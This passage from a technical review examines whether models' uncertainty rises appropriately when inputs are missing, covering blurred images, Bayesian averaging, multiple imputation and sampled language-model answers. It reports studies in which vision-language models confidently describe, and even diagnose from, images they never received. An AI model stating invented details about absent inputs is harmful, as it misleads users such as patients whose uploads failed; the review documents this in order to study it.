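The guarantee still holds, but it applies when predictions for the same patients are compared with and without a value. A study that compares complete files with incomplete ones is comparing different patients, and uncertainty may legitimately be lower for those with incomplete files.

For a related reason, experiments that delete information can make a good model look bad. A researcher might erase the test results from the files of tested patients, 26% of whom have the disease. If the erasure leaves no trace, each file looks like that of a patient whose doctor saw no need for a test. A model that has learned how doctors order tests would then predict a 0.8% chance of disease and look badly overconfident. The researcher can avoid this by stating in the file that the laboratory ran the test and lost the result. Van Buuren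 lists data missing not at random among the cases that still need study.

### When the reasoner's model is wrong

The expectation in the inequality uses the reasoner's own probabilities. If those are wrong, uncertainty can rise with information even when averaged over many real cases. For example, suppose a reasoner assumes the 1% base rate in a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease. The test is as accurate as before, so half the results are positive. The test raises the reasoner's average entropy from 0.081 bits to 0.50 bits, because its entropy is 1 bit after every positive result.

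This reasoner fails the directional test because hiding the test results would make it more certain on average. It applies Bayes' rule correctly but assumes the wrong base rate. Without the results, it gives 99% to "healthy" and is wrong about half the patients. Seeing the results makes it less certain on average, as it should, but its probabilities are still wrong, since 99% of the patients who test positive in this clinic have the disease.

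DeGroot suggests that a person who receives much more or much less information than expected should ask whether the model behind the expectation is reasonable. This reasoner expected about 2% of results to be positive, and a few dozen patients would be enough to show that something is wrong. In *Value of Partial Information*, Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) point out that Blackwell's analysis applies to people who know how the observations arise. They study decisions by people who only partly know this.

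Like the networks trained on incomplete inputs, language models do not necessarily give consistent probabilities for the same question with and without a document, so the guarantee may not apply to them either.

### Which tests are fair

A fair test of the directional reading removes the same kind of information from many questions and compares average uncertainty before and after. The results in the sample must also occur about as often as a correct reasoner would expect. If a benchmark included only people with the 1% disease, a correct reasoner unaware of this selection would start out 99% confident that each person was healthy. It would be wrong every time, and positive test results would make it less certain. Exam questions and published case reports can cause this problem in practice because they tend to favour unusual diagnoses.

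The average must include the cases in which information raised the uncertainty. Van Buuren's "resolution ratio" divides the fall in entropy due to the context by the entropy without context, and replaces negative values with zero, which can make the context look more useful than it is. In the 1% example, the ratio is zero after a positive result and 0.98 after a negative one, for an average of 0.96, but the test removes only 74% of the entropy on average.

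Comparing confidence with accuracy over many questions is a stricter test, and it can reveal errors that a single question cannot. When van Buuren asked his model what AFC stands for without giving it the paragraph, every sampled answer named Asian football's governing body, but the correct answer was "American Football Conference". On this one question, the model might have made a reasonable guess that happened to be wrong. But among the questions that it always answered correctly with the paragraph, 95 had an entropy of about zero without it, and the model got 41 of those wrong. A well-calibrated model that gave the same answer almost every time would not be wrong on 43% of such questions, even though ten identical samples do not prove that a model is 100% confident.

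Researchers can also score the probabilities themselves with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting honestly. Pruss (2025) connects these rules to Blackwell's ordering, since each rule corresponds to a convex function. More information therefore never worsens a correct reasoner's expected score under any proper rule. Unlike entropy, these scores depend on the true answers, so a model cannot do well just by becoming less confident whenever text is missing.

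Demanding that uncertainty rise on every question is unfair. Zhang and colleagues use one fair measure and one unfair measure in their guessing games. The fair one groups turns by how far the game has progressed and compares average confidence with average accuracy in each group. The other, Kendall's τ, is calculated from every pair of turns within a game. It is the number of pairs in which confidence rose minus the number in which it fell, divided by the total number of pairs. A model therefore scores 1 only if its confidence rises at every turn.

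A correct reasoner would sometimes score below 1 on Kendall's τ. Suppose the clues so far leave three cities with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the next clue rules out the most likely one. The other two rise to 0.5 each, so confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and entropy rises from 0.92 to 1 bit, although fewer candidates remain. For two of their four datasets, Zhang and colleagues kept only games that ended with a correct guess and no other plausible candidate. Confidence is therefore likely to rise overall in those games, but it can still fall along the way, and they ask only that it "typically" not fall from one turn to the next. Kendall's τ can still help to compare models on the same games, but a score of 1 is not the standard for correct reasoning.

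## Neural networks given degraded or blank inputs

Photographs are easy to degrade gradually, so much of the early evidence comes from image classifiers. Blur is a fair test because a blurred picture can be made from the sharp one, so it contains no additional information. By Blackwell's theorem, a correct reasoner who understood the blur would be less certain, on average, with the blurred picture than with the sharp one.

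### Distorted photographs

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared seven ways of getting probabilities out of a neural network. They trained networks on clean photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of object, and ImageNet, which has a thousand, then tested them on photographs distorted in 16 ways at five intensities. They write that predictions should ideally become more uncertain as the distortion increases, "assuming shift degrades accuracy". That condition brings their standard close to the calibrated reading.

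They measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. The table gives the median and upper quartile of this error over the 80 distorted versions of each test set. A quarter of the versions had an error above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
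|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not run | not run |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by one constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on clean images. The constant stays the same when the images get worse, so the correction stops working. Variational inference is an approximate Bayesian method that fits a simple distribution over the parameters. Dropout switches off random parts of the network and averages the predictions from many runs. The ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained separately from different random starting points.

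Calibration got worse as distortion increased under every method. In the worst quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 sets, the ordinary network's confidence was off by about 29 percentage points or more. The ensemble performed best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Ovadia and colleagues also tried single networks with twice as many filters, which did no better than smaller ones under medium or heavy distortion. The ensemble's advantage therefore does not seem to come from its size alone.

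Some of the tests remove no information. One test shifted each handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset across the image, so that whatever left one edge reappeared at the other. Someone who knew the distance could undo the shift, so a correct reasoner could stay as certain as before. The networks made more mistakes because the shifted digits were unfamiliar, and their confidence should have fallen along with their accuracy. The test therefore measures how networks handle unfamiliar inputs rather than missing information.

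*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* comes closest to testing missing inputs in its experiment on online advertisements. A network estimated the chance of a click from 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and each categorical value was replaced, with a fixed probability, by a random new one. Ensembles gave the best probabilities at most levels of replacement, but dropout did better once more than 60% of the categorical values were random. Temperature scaling did worse than no correction. Nothing in the input marked which values were random, so the network had no cue to average over the possible real ones. Placeholders like those in *Knockout* would have provided that cue.

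### Why a more exact Bayesian average can do worse

The approximate Bayesian methods in that comparison replace the integral over the parameters with something that takes less computation. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) found that computing the integral more exactly often gives much worse results. The paper used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method that draws parameter settings from something close to the true posterior. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the resulting Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary one. On the most heavily pixelated images, which people can still recognize, the Bayesian network got 44% right and the ordinary network got 69%.

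The cause is easiest to see with MNIST, where the corner pixels are black in every training image. A neuron in the first layer computes

z = max(0, Σ xᵢwᵢ + b),

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, wᵢ its weight and b a constant. A corner pixel always has brightness 0, so its weight never affects a prediction during training. The data therefore carry no information about that weight. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for this one is the same as its prior, however many digits the network sees. Ordinary training behaves differently, because it penalizes large weights and so pushes a weight with no effect to zero.

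Suppose noise brightens the corners of a test image. The ordinary network multiplies the new values by zero, so they have no effect, while the Bayesian network multiplies them by random draws from the prior. In the MNIST experiments the prior had a standard deviation of 0.1, so if 100 such pixels went from 0 to 1, they would add a random number with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1 to a neuron's sum.

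Averaging over many draws does not cancel this noise, because the neuron turns negative sums into zero. For example, a neuron whose sum should be −1 should output 0. If the corners add +2 in half of the draws and −2 in the other half, its output is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, which averages to 0.5. In a model that is linear in its parameters, the positive and negative errors would cancel in the average prediction.

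Izmailov and colleagues prove that the result for black corners also holds for any direction in which the training inputs do not vary, including fixed relations among neighbouring pixels. Noise breaks such relations, and it did the most damage on CIFAR-10. Rotating or stretching an image is more likely to preserve them, and the Bayesian networks did better on those images than on noisy ones. Very small training sets cause the same problem, because their inputs happen not to vary in many directions. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian network got 53.4% right and the ordinary one 66.4%, but with 1,000 digits both got about 90%.

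Some doubt about a digit with bright corners may be reasonable, since the Bayesian network was trained on nothing like it, but Izmailov and colleagues argue that a good account of uncertainty should not leave the network almost totally ignorant about an image that is still clearly recognizable. The calibration results are more mixed than the accuracy results. On average over the distortions, the Bayesian networks were better calibrated than ordinary ones. Under heavy distortion, though, they were much worse calibrated than ensembles, and for strong pixelation and one kind of noise they were also worse than ordinary networks. The Bayesian networks apply Bayes' rule nearly correctly, but they start from a prior that lets corner pixels matter, and the data cannot correct it. The resulting spread in their predictions therefore reflects that prior, not uncertainty about what the undamaged image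 looked like.

The ranking changes when an informative input disappears. In a separate experiment, Izmailov and colleagues altered ten pixels in each training image to reveal which digit it showed, then tested networks on images without this clue.

| Convolutional network | Accuracy without the clue | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.6% | −2.21 |
| Bayesian | 64.3% | −1.33 |
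| Ensemble | 73.0% | −1.04 |

The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. A network that always gave each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 would score −2.30. The ordinary network scored hardly better, although it got almost half the digits right, so it must have been very confident in many of its wrong answers. Both kinds of averaging reduced this overconfidence. However, no network received a signal that the clue was missing, and the experiment did not compare any network's probabilities with the correct ones.

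Later work shows that how well averaging over parameters works depends heavily on the choice of prior. Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior whose spread in each direction depends on how much the training inputs vary in that direction. With this prior, the Bayesian networks performed about as well as ensembles on most distortions, but it did not help with the missing clue. Sampling also required so much computation that most experiments were limited to small networks.

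A wide distribution over a network's parameters need not make its predictions uncertain. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, studied networks that predict properties of molecules and have a Bayesian final layer. Going from 1% to 20% of the training data roughly doubled the average spread of that layer's weights, from 0.05 to 0.11, but the predictions became more certain. The variance of a prediction is approximately Σ zᵢ²σᵢ², where zᵢ is the strength of an internal feature and σᵢ is the spread of its weight. With more data, the networks relied on features whose weights had little spread, so the other weights added little to the variance. The pattern may partly depend on the variational approximation used in the study, but the result means that one cannot infer a prediction's uncertainty from the spread of the weights alone.

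### More data and larger models

Modern networks have far more data and parameters than those in the distortion experiments, and two groups have measured how this affects Bayesian and ensemble uncertainty. Their main experiments vary the training data and model size, not the information in the input, so they concern parameter uncertainty and do not directly test whether uncertainty grows as inputs become less informative.

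In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on growing shares of a dataset and split the entropy of the classifiers' predictions into the standard aleatoric and epistemic parts. For simple models, theory predicts that the epistemic part shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. In the experiments, it generally followed a power of N, but the exponent varied with the method and the training procedure. With one training procedure, it rose as data were added. In larger networks, it rose, stayed flat or fell, depending on the method and the type of network. In several experiments, the aleatoric part also fell with more data, although by definition it should not.

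Rosso and colleagues conclude that even large datasets leave epistemic uncertainty worth measuring. But the numbers depend on the method, so some caution seems warranted about what they measure. The researchers also tested their classifiers on the distorted CIFAR-10 images, but averaged the results over all five intensities, so one cannot tell whether uncertainty increased with distortion.

For language models, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, argue that an ensemble reveals only part of its own error. The loss of a language model is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece of text that actually came next. Some of this loss, E, is unavoidable because the text so far does not determine what follows. They divide the rest in two:

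average member's loss − E = (average member's loss − ensemble's loss) + (ensemble's loss − E).

The first bracket is the improvement from pooling the members' predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call it visible because it grows with the members' disagreement. The second bracket is invisible because it includes the mistakes that all the members share.

Both parts of the error shrink as models grow, and the invisible part shrinks faster. In the Qwen family of open models, the visible part scales as model size to the power −0.118 and the invisible part as model size to the power −0.276. A model ten times as large would then have 24% less visible error and 47% less invisible error, so an ensemble would reveal a larger share of the remaining error. That share depends on an estimate of E, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues name as their most important limitation. Ensembles that take less compute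 to train also reveal much less error than full ones. According to their fitted curve, models that share the first half of their training disagree about 63% less than fully separate models, and models that differ only in small add-on modules disagree even less.

One of their experiments does vary the input. They gave three pairs of Qwen models different amounts of preceding text, up to 32,768 tokens, and measured how much each pair disagreed about the same next tokens. Disagreement dropped sharply at first but changed little beyond 16 tokens. More context normally keeps improving a language model's predictions, so disagreement is a poor measure of how much relevant text is missing.

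If five networks all give the patient with the lost blood test the correct probability of 0.39, they do not disagree, even though the diagnosis is uncertain. In the equation above, missing text mostly raises E. An engineer who wants to detect missing inputs should therefore measure the entropy of the pooled prediction rather than the disagreement between the networks. Even the entropy will be too low if every network fills in the missing input with the same wrong guess.

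### Inputs reduced to fragments

Older experiments removed nearly all of the input. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the least important word from a question or sentence for as long as the network kept its answer. Often only one or two words were left, and they made no sense to people, but the networks' confidence stayed high. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*, similarly masked 95% of each image. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 still made confident predictions from the scattered pixels that remained, in which people could not recognize anything.

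Both procedures search for the fragment that best preserves the network's answer, so they don't fairly test the requirement, even though their results look like violations. As the previous section explained, a fair test removes the same kind of information from many cases and averages the results. Even if a network becomes less certain on average when pixels are removed at random, some of an image's many possible fragments will still support a confident answer.

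Human inability to recognize the fragments is also the wrong standard for judging a model's confidence. Carter and colleagues showed that their scattered pixels were valid statistical signals within the benchmark, since networks could reach high test accuracy from those pixels alone. High confidence can therefore be correct for CIFAR-10, but it would be risky for photographs from elsewhere, where the same pixels may indicate nothing. High confidence is harder to defend for the few leftover words in the text experiments, but even there a uniform distribution is correct only if the words carry no information and the answers are equally common.

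In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, a few labelled examples of a task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. They then entered a string such as "N/A" in place of the next review. The model often strongly favoured one label. They rescaled its probabilities so that all labels were equally likely for "N/A", which often improved accuracy on real inputs by a large margin.

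A uniform answer is right here if positive and negative reviews are equally common. But if three of the four examples in the prompt are positive, a reasoner who treats them as a random sample of reviews should lean towards "positive" for an unseen review. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 also favoured labels for worse reasons, such as their appearing last in the prompt. Their correction removes both the justified preference and the unjustified ones.

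### Questions about absent images

Vision-language models, which accept pictures along with text, allow a clean blank-input test because a researcher can ask about a picture without attaching it. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on questions such as whether a photograph contains a baseball glove. They blacked out part of the image, mixed the image with random noise, or left it out.

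Without the image, accuracy fell to about the level of chance, and the models gave "yes" and "no" similar probabilities. Most models stayed well above chance when most of the image was black or noisy. Lan and colleagues also deleted image data inside four of the models. With 75% of it gone, accuracy fell by only about 3% in two of them, and in the other two it did not fall steadily as more was deleted. They expected accuracy to fall in proportion to the damage, but a correct reasoner's accuracy would not, because neighbouring parts of a photograph carry much the same information, and a quarter of the picture may be enough to recognize a baseball game.

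The models also had the option of answering "unknown". The table shows how often four of them chose it. The other three almost never did.

| Model | Full image | 75% black | 75% noise | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-12B | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Gemma-12B and Qwen3-32B answered "unknown" to about four in five questions about a noisy image, but never when there was no image. "Unknown" is almost certainly the correct answer without an image, since nobody can tell what is in a photograph that does not exist. Visible noise may prompt the models to answer "unknown", whereas a missing image provides no such cue. The two measures of uncertainty also conflict. Without an image, the models gave "yes" and "no" nearly equal probabilities, as they should if half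 the answers are "yes", but the options they chose did not show users this uncertainty.

In another test, Lan and colleagues blacked out only the object in question and counted every "yes" as an error. On the main benchmark, the models still said "yes" to between 67% and 94% of the questions. This scoring is too strict, because a black shape like a glove at the end of a baseball player's arm is good evidence of a glove, and the object had been in every original image. In a different version, image-editing software replaced the object with something unrelated, so the right answer was clearly "no". Six models wrongly said "yes" to between 27% and 63% of those questions.

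Larger commercial models often describe pictures that they never received. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from 20 categories with the images removed. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, without mentioning that there was no image. With extra instructions of the sort common in benchmark tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. These models date from 2025 and the rates may differ for their successors, though Asadi and colleagues found that a newer version sometimes did this more often than the one it replaced.

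They also asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a picture of a skin lesion, without providing the image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common in total. The diagnoses varied enough between samples that a researcher measuring response entropy would find considerable uncertainty, but a patient whose upload failed would see only one diagnosis, often stated without any doubt. Similarly, a statistician who did one round of multiple imputation and reported the result as the data would hide the uncertainty about the missing values.

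*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains these inventions in the same way. The training data contain no questions with missing images, so models don't learn how to handle them. A model infers a likely image from the question and answers about that. Images tend to enter training data because they show something noteworthy, so the invented ones lean towards disease. In the paper's account, the model uses the single most likely image, but the variety in Gemini-3-Pro's diagnoses suggests that this model, at least, draws different images in repeated samples. Either way, the invented images reflect what people chose to publish, which may not match the X-rays that people ask chatbots about. The best reply is that the image is missing. If a model must guess, its guess should follow the frequency of diseases among these users, and there is no reason to expect all diseases to be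 equally common.

### What a model can answer without the picture

When images are removed from a multiple-choice benchmark, a uniform distribution over the answers would often be wrong because the question still contains clues to the answer. Asadi and colleagues ran four commercial models on six benchmarks without the images, and on average the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every commercial model they compared, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A calibrated model's confidence would therefore fall only to the accuracy it has without the images.

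Vision-language models' accuracy depends on the image much more in some subjects than in others. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports that having the image raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points in one of its ten domains and by 77.3 points in another. For 46% of the questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image, but this number is hard to interpret because a lucky guess by any of the five counts. The models in *Seeing without Looking* fell to about chance without the image on all three of its benchmarks, so the results also depend on the models and the questions.

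Asadi and colleagues found that a model performed markedly worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. A coherent reasoner would do equally well in both cases, because the question's text is the same and so the best guess is too. They suggest that an explicit request to guess makes models more conservative. Since a model's accuracy without an image depends on the prompt, a researcher comparing it with confidence has to measure both with the same prompt.

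A model's confidence can also respond to the form of its input instead of the content. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced photographs with detailed written descriptions, and the open model LLaVA became severely overconfident. An image generator then drew a new picture from each description, and LLaVA's calibration partly recovered when it received this picture with the question. The generator never saw the photograph, so its picture can contain no more information about the photograph than the description does. At least some of the overconfidence must therefore come from how LLaVA handles text in place of a picture, not from a lack of information.

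A more direct test is to ask a model whether the missing input would change its answer, and then supply it. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) applies this test to ten models that receive only part of an input, such as the text without the image. In 78 of 80 combinations of model and condition, the answer changed more often than the model had predicted, and in the other two it never changed. On one dataset, MM-IMDb, the models typically predicted only 14% of the changes that occurred. The test doesn't require choosing a correct distribution for a blank input, because the predictions can be compared with how often the answer actually changes. In practice, a model that underestimates the value of a missing X-ray may answer without requesting it.

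Models recognize that a question has no definite answer much more often in some cases than in others. *TRAPSBench* (2026) compared questions that make no sense, such as one about the weight of a colour, with questions that the visual evidence cannot settle. All sixteen models recognized the nonsensical questions more often, typically by a factor of about four. The difference was smaller when the visual evidence was insufficient because something blocked the view of an object. Even a perfect reasoner would treat the two kinds of question differently, since a question about the weight of a colour has no answer, while an unpredictable event still has more and less likely outcomes. The expected response in this test is to decline to answer, but a wide distribution over possible answers would also be correct for the visual questions.

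Instead of assuming what a model should answer when it has no evidence, researchers can measure what it does answer and use that as its prior. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) does so for questions where a text supports one answer and an image another. It records a model's log-odds between the two answers with neither source (π₀), with the text alone (s_T) and with the image alone (s_V). If the sources are independent given the answer, Bayes' rule predicts log-odds of

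s_T + s_V − π₀

with both. Suppose the odds in favour of the text's answer are 2 to 1 with no evidence, 8 to 1 with the text and 1 to 3 with the image. The text has multiplied the odds by 4 and the image has divided them by 6, so with both the odds should be 4 to 3, a probability of 0.57. A tester who assumed even odds at the start would expect 8 to 3, or 0.73, and would wrongly find fault with a model that answered 0.57.

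## Language models sampled repeatedly as text is removed

Van Buuren gradually shortened paragraphs, asked a language model the same question many times at each length, and measured how much its answers varied. He interprets the variation through multiple imputation, so his argument depends on how closely repeated answers resemble repeated imputations.

### Multiple imputation and Rubin's rules

Suppose a clinic wants to estimate its average waiting time, but some patients' times are missing. Multiple imputation fills the gaps with random draws, repeats this to create m completed datasets, and analyses each one. According to van Buuren (2007), m is typically between 3 and 10. In his textbook section *Multiple imputation in a nutshell*, he stresses that the m results differ only because nobody knows which values to fill in.

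In an invented example, five completed datasets give average waits of 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 minutes. Each estimate also has a variance of 4, because the clinic studied only a sample of its patients. Rubin's rules take the mean, 11, as the pooled estimate and build its variance from two parts. The within-imputation variance U is the average of the five variances, here 4. The between-imputation variance B measures how much the five estimates differ:

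B = [(−2)² + (−1)² + 0² + 1² + 2²] / (5 − 1) = 2.5.

The total variance is

T = U + (1 + 1/m)B = 4 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 7.

The 1/m term allows for the error from using only five imputations. The gaps contribute 3 of the 7 units of variance and raise the standard error from 2 to about 2.65 minutes. If the clinic filled each gap only once, it would have a single estimate with a variance of 4 and no way to calculate B. If no times were missing, the five datasets would be identical and B would be zero.

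Random draws alone don't make B large enough. Suppose the clinic predicts the missing waiting times from hour of arrival, using a straight line fitted to only 20 complete records. Another 20 patients would have given a somewhat different line. If all five imputations add random noise to the same line, they leave out the uncertainty about the line itself, and B is too small. "Proper" imputation, in Rubin's sense, draws a new line from its posterior for each dataset and then draws the missing times around that line. These two draws correspond to the two nested averages in the full Bayesian treatment, over the parameters and over the missing input.

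### How well the analogy fits

Van Buuren matches the parts of this method to the parts of a sampling experiment. He calls the language model an implicit imputer.

| Multiple imputation | Repeated sampling from a language model |
|---|---|
| Quantity of interest | Correct answer to the question |
| Observed and missing values | Text shown and text removed |
| Model that draws the missing values | Implicit in the language model |
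| Estimate from one completed dataset | One sampled answer |
| Pooled estimate | Frequencies of the sampled answers |
| Within-imputation variance U | Log-probability of a single answer (not measured) |
| Between-imputation variance B | Response entropy |
| Total variance T | Not estimated |

Anyone can inspect imputed values. According to the review *Multiple Imputation* (2018), everyone who analyses a public file can use the same imputations, so differences in their results do not come from how they handled missing data. The language model, however, never produces the missing text, so nobody can check whether the implied paragraphs are plausible, or whether the model represents them at all. It may have learned only how often each answer follows such a question, as the networks trained with *Knockout* learn a probability without modelling the lost blood test.

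Response entropy is also a poor match for B. If asked how a fair coin will land, a well-calibrated model answers "heads" half the time, for an entropy of 0.69 nats, although no useful text is missing. In multiple imputation, every completed dataset would give the same estimate, a probability of 0.5, and B would be zero. Sampled answers vary both because text is missing and because the outcome is uncertain even with the full text, so their entropy is closer to the total T. The nearest counterpart to B is the fall in entropy when the missing text is restored.

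There is also no rule for putting entropy into Rubin's formula. Van Buuren writes in *Future developments*, another section of the textbook, that the theory summarizes estimates by their mean and variance, and that how to combine the two sources of variation for whole distributions remains unsolved. The formula works directly when the answer is a number. For example, van Buuren suggests that a model could estimate a developmental score several times from a caregiver's incomplete report.

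Finally, sampling at a given temperature draws every answer from the same fitted parameters, just as the five improper imputations came from the same line, so the answers are not posterior draws. Their spread can show the uncertainty in the model's probabilities, but not the uncertainty about whether those probabilities are right.

In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) tested language models at filling in missing survey answers. For each of 140 questions from American opinion surveys, they took 500 respondents, deleted half the answers and filled each gap five times. They used the completed data to estimate how strongly the answer was related to political ideology. A valid 95% interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time, and the table shows how often the intervals did. The columns differ in how the deleted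 answers were chosen.

| Method | Chance | Respondent's ideology | The missing answer itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 similar respondents as examples | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| TabPFN | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Predictive mean matching | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The first two rows show an open language model from OpenAI, and TabPFN is a neural network for tables of data. Predictive mean matching is a standard statistical method that fills each gap by copying the real answer of one of the respondents whose predicted answers are similar. It was the only method in the comparison that drew new parameters for each imputation, as proper imputation requires.

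The language models' intervals missed the true value too often, but improper sampling may not be the main reason. Holtdirk and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times for two questions with a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its intervals were wide enough for the variation in its estimates, but the estimates were centred on the wrong value. Both models did worst on surveys about race and about gender and leadership, where Qwen's coverage fell as low as 0.50. Unlike in van Buuren's setting, the models wrote out a probability for each answer option, and the researchers drew the imputations from those probabilities.

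### The experiment with shortened paragraphs

Van Buuren used SQuAD, a 2016 benchmark that pairs each question with a paragraph containing a short answer. He drew 400 paragraphs and one question for each. The model, GPT-4o mini, saw none of the paragraph, the first 10%, 30% or 50% of its characters, or all of it. In each condition, it answered each question ten times in one to three words, at a temperature of 0.7 and in separate requests. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference answer, ignoring minor differences in wording such as a missing article.

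He sorted the questions by what happened with the full paragraph and with none.

| Group | Questions | Answers with the full paragraph | Answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | 54 | Always right | Always right |
| Biased | 41 | Always right | Always the same wrong answer |
| Uncertain | 175 | Always right | Varied |
| Other | 130 | Not always right | Any |

One of the uncertain questions asks for the theme of Super Bowl 50. With the paragraph, the model always answered "golden anniversary", which is correct. Van Buuren prints five of the answers it gave without the paragraph: "Celebration of greatness", "Legacy Game", "Celebration of Champions" twice, and "Broncos vs. Panthers". The most frequent answer has a share of 2/5, so the sampling-based confidence is 0.4. The entropy is

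H = −0.4 ln 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.37 + 0.97 ≈ 1.33 nats.

Both measures rightly indicate doubt, since none of the five answers is correct.

The entropy depends on which answers count as the same. For the question of what AFC stands for, the printed samples include both "Asian Football Conference" and "Asian Football Confederation", yet the reported entropy is zero, so van Buuren must have merged them. He warns that exact string matching can overstate the spread of answers when a model paraphrases.

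Small samples have the opposite effect. They make a model look less uncertain than it is by both measures, especially when its true uncertainty is highest. The entropy of ten sampled answers can't exceed ln 10, about 2.3 nats, even if the model has a hundred equally likely answers and a true entropy of 4.6. Confidence can't fall below 0.1 with ten samples, although the true probability of each answer in this example is 0.01.

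In symbols, van Buuren's resolution ratio is

ρ = max(0, H₀ − H) / H₀,

where H₀ is the entropy without the paragraph and H the entropy with all or part of it. For the Super Bowl theme, the full paragraph brings the entropy from 1.33 to 0, so ρ = 1. The ratio needs only two sets of samples and no access to the model's internals.

Van Buuren reports a ratio of 0.81 for the whole sample with the full paragraph. If the entropy without the paragraph is exactly zero for the 95 memorized and biased questions, as in his examples, their ratio is defined as zero, and a simple average over all 400 questions could not exceed 305/400, or 0.76. The reported figure must then either leave out such questions or divide one average entropy by another, and he does not explain which.

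The zeros also make the ratio misleading for individual questions. On the 41 biased questions, the ratio is zero even though the paragraph changes every answer from wrong to right. An engineer who used the ratio to decide which documents a model needs would discard those that correct the model's most confident mistakes.

### Whether confidence fails and entropy succeeds

Van Buuren concludes that entropy reflects missing information but confidence does not. His strongest evidence comes from 148 questions that depend heavily on their paragraphs. Without the paragraph, accuracy on these questions is 0.05, but confidence is still 0.52.

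The rules for choosing these questions determine much of the result. Van Buuren required an entropy of at most 0.05 with the full paragraph. Nine identical answers and one different one give 0.33, so all ten had to agree, which made confidence with the full paragraph 1.0. He also required accuracy to fall by at least 0.6 without the paragraph and entropy there to be at least 0.5, which limits confidence to 0.8. Accuracy with the full paragraph had to be 1.0 as well, because ten identical answers are either all right or all wrong, and accuracy can't fall if they are all wrong.

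Confidence dropped from 1.0 to 0.52 when the paragraph was removed. The selection guaranteed only 20 points of this 48-point drop, so confidence clearly passes the directional test here. It fails the calibrated test because accuracy fell by 95 points. With no text, the model still gave its most common answer about half the time and was almost always wrong.

Entropy is exempt from this criticism only because it is not a probability. An entropy of 1.33 nats is not an estimate of how often the model is right, so it cannot be compared with an accuracy of 0.05. Both measures are computed from the same ten answers. When the model gives only two different answers, either measure determines the other, so one cannot be informative if the other is not.

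With three or more answers, entropy also reflects how the less frequent ones are spread, as in the example of the tired patient. To see whether this helps predict accuracy, van Buuren fitted a separate quadratic curve for each measure. The table gives each measure's R², the share of the variance in accuracy between questions that its curve explains.

| Questions | Share of paragraph shown | R² from confidence | R² from entropy |
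|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 10% | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| All 400 | 30% | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| All 400 | 50% | 0.186 | 0.243 |
| The 148 | 10% | 0.251 | 0.306 |
| The 148 | 30% | 0.289 | 0.335 |
| The 148 | 50% | 0.307 | 0.355 |

Entropy did better in every row, by 0.037 to 0.057. Van Buuren correctly describes the largest difference as 31% more explained variance, but even entropy leaves about three quarters of the variance unexplained in the full sample. He gives no margins of error for the differences. The comparison also doesn't measure overconfidence, because the fitted curve can map a confidence of 0.52 to an accuracy of 0.05. Such a curve can be fitted for confidence as well as for entropy.

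However, a single curve might not work at every text length. Among the 148 questions, the model answered those with the same resolution ratio more accurately when it had seen more of the paragraph.

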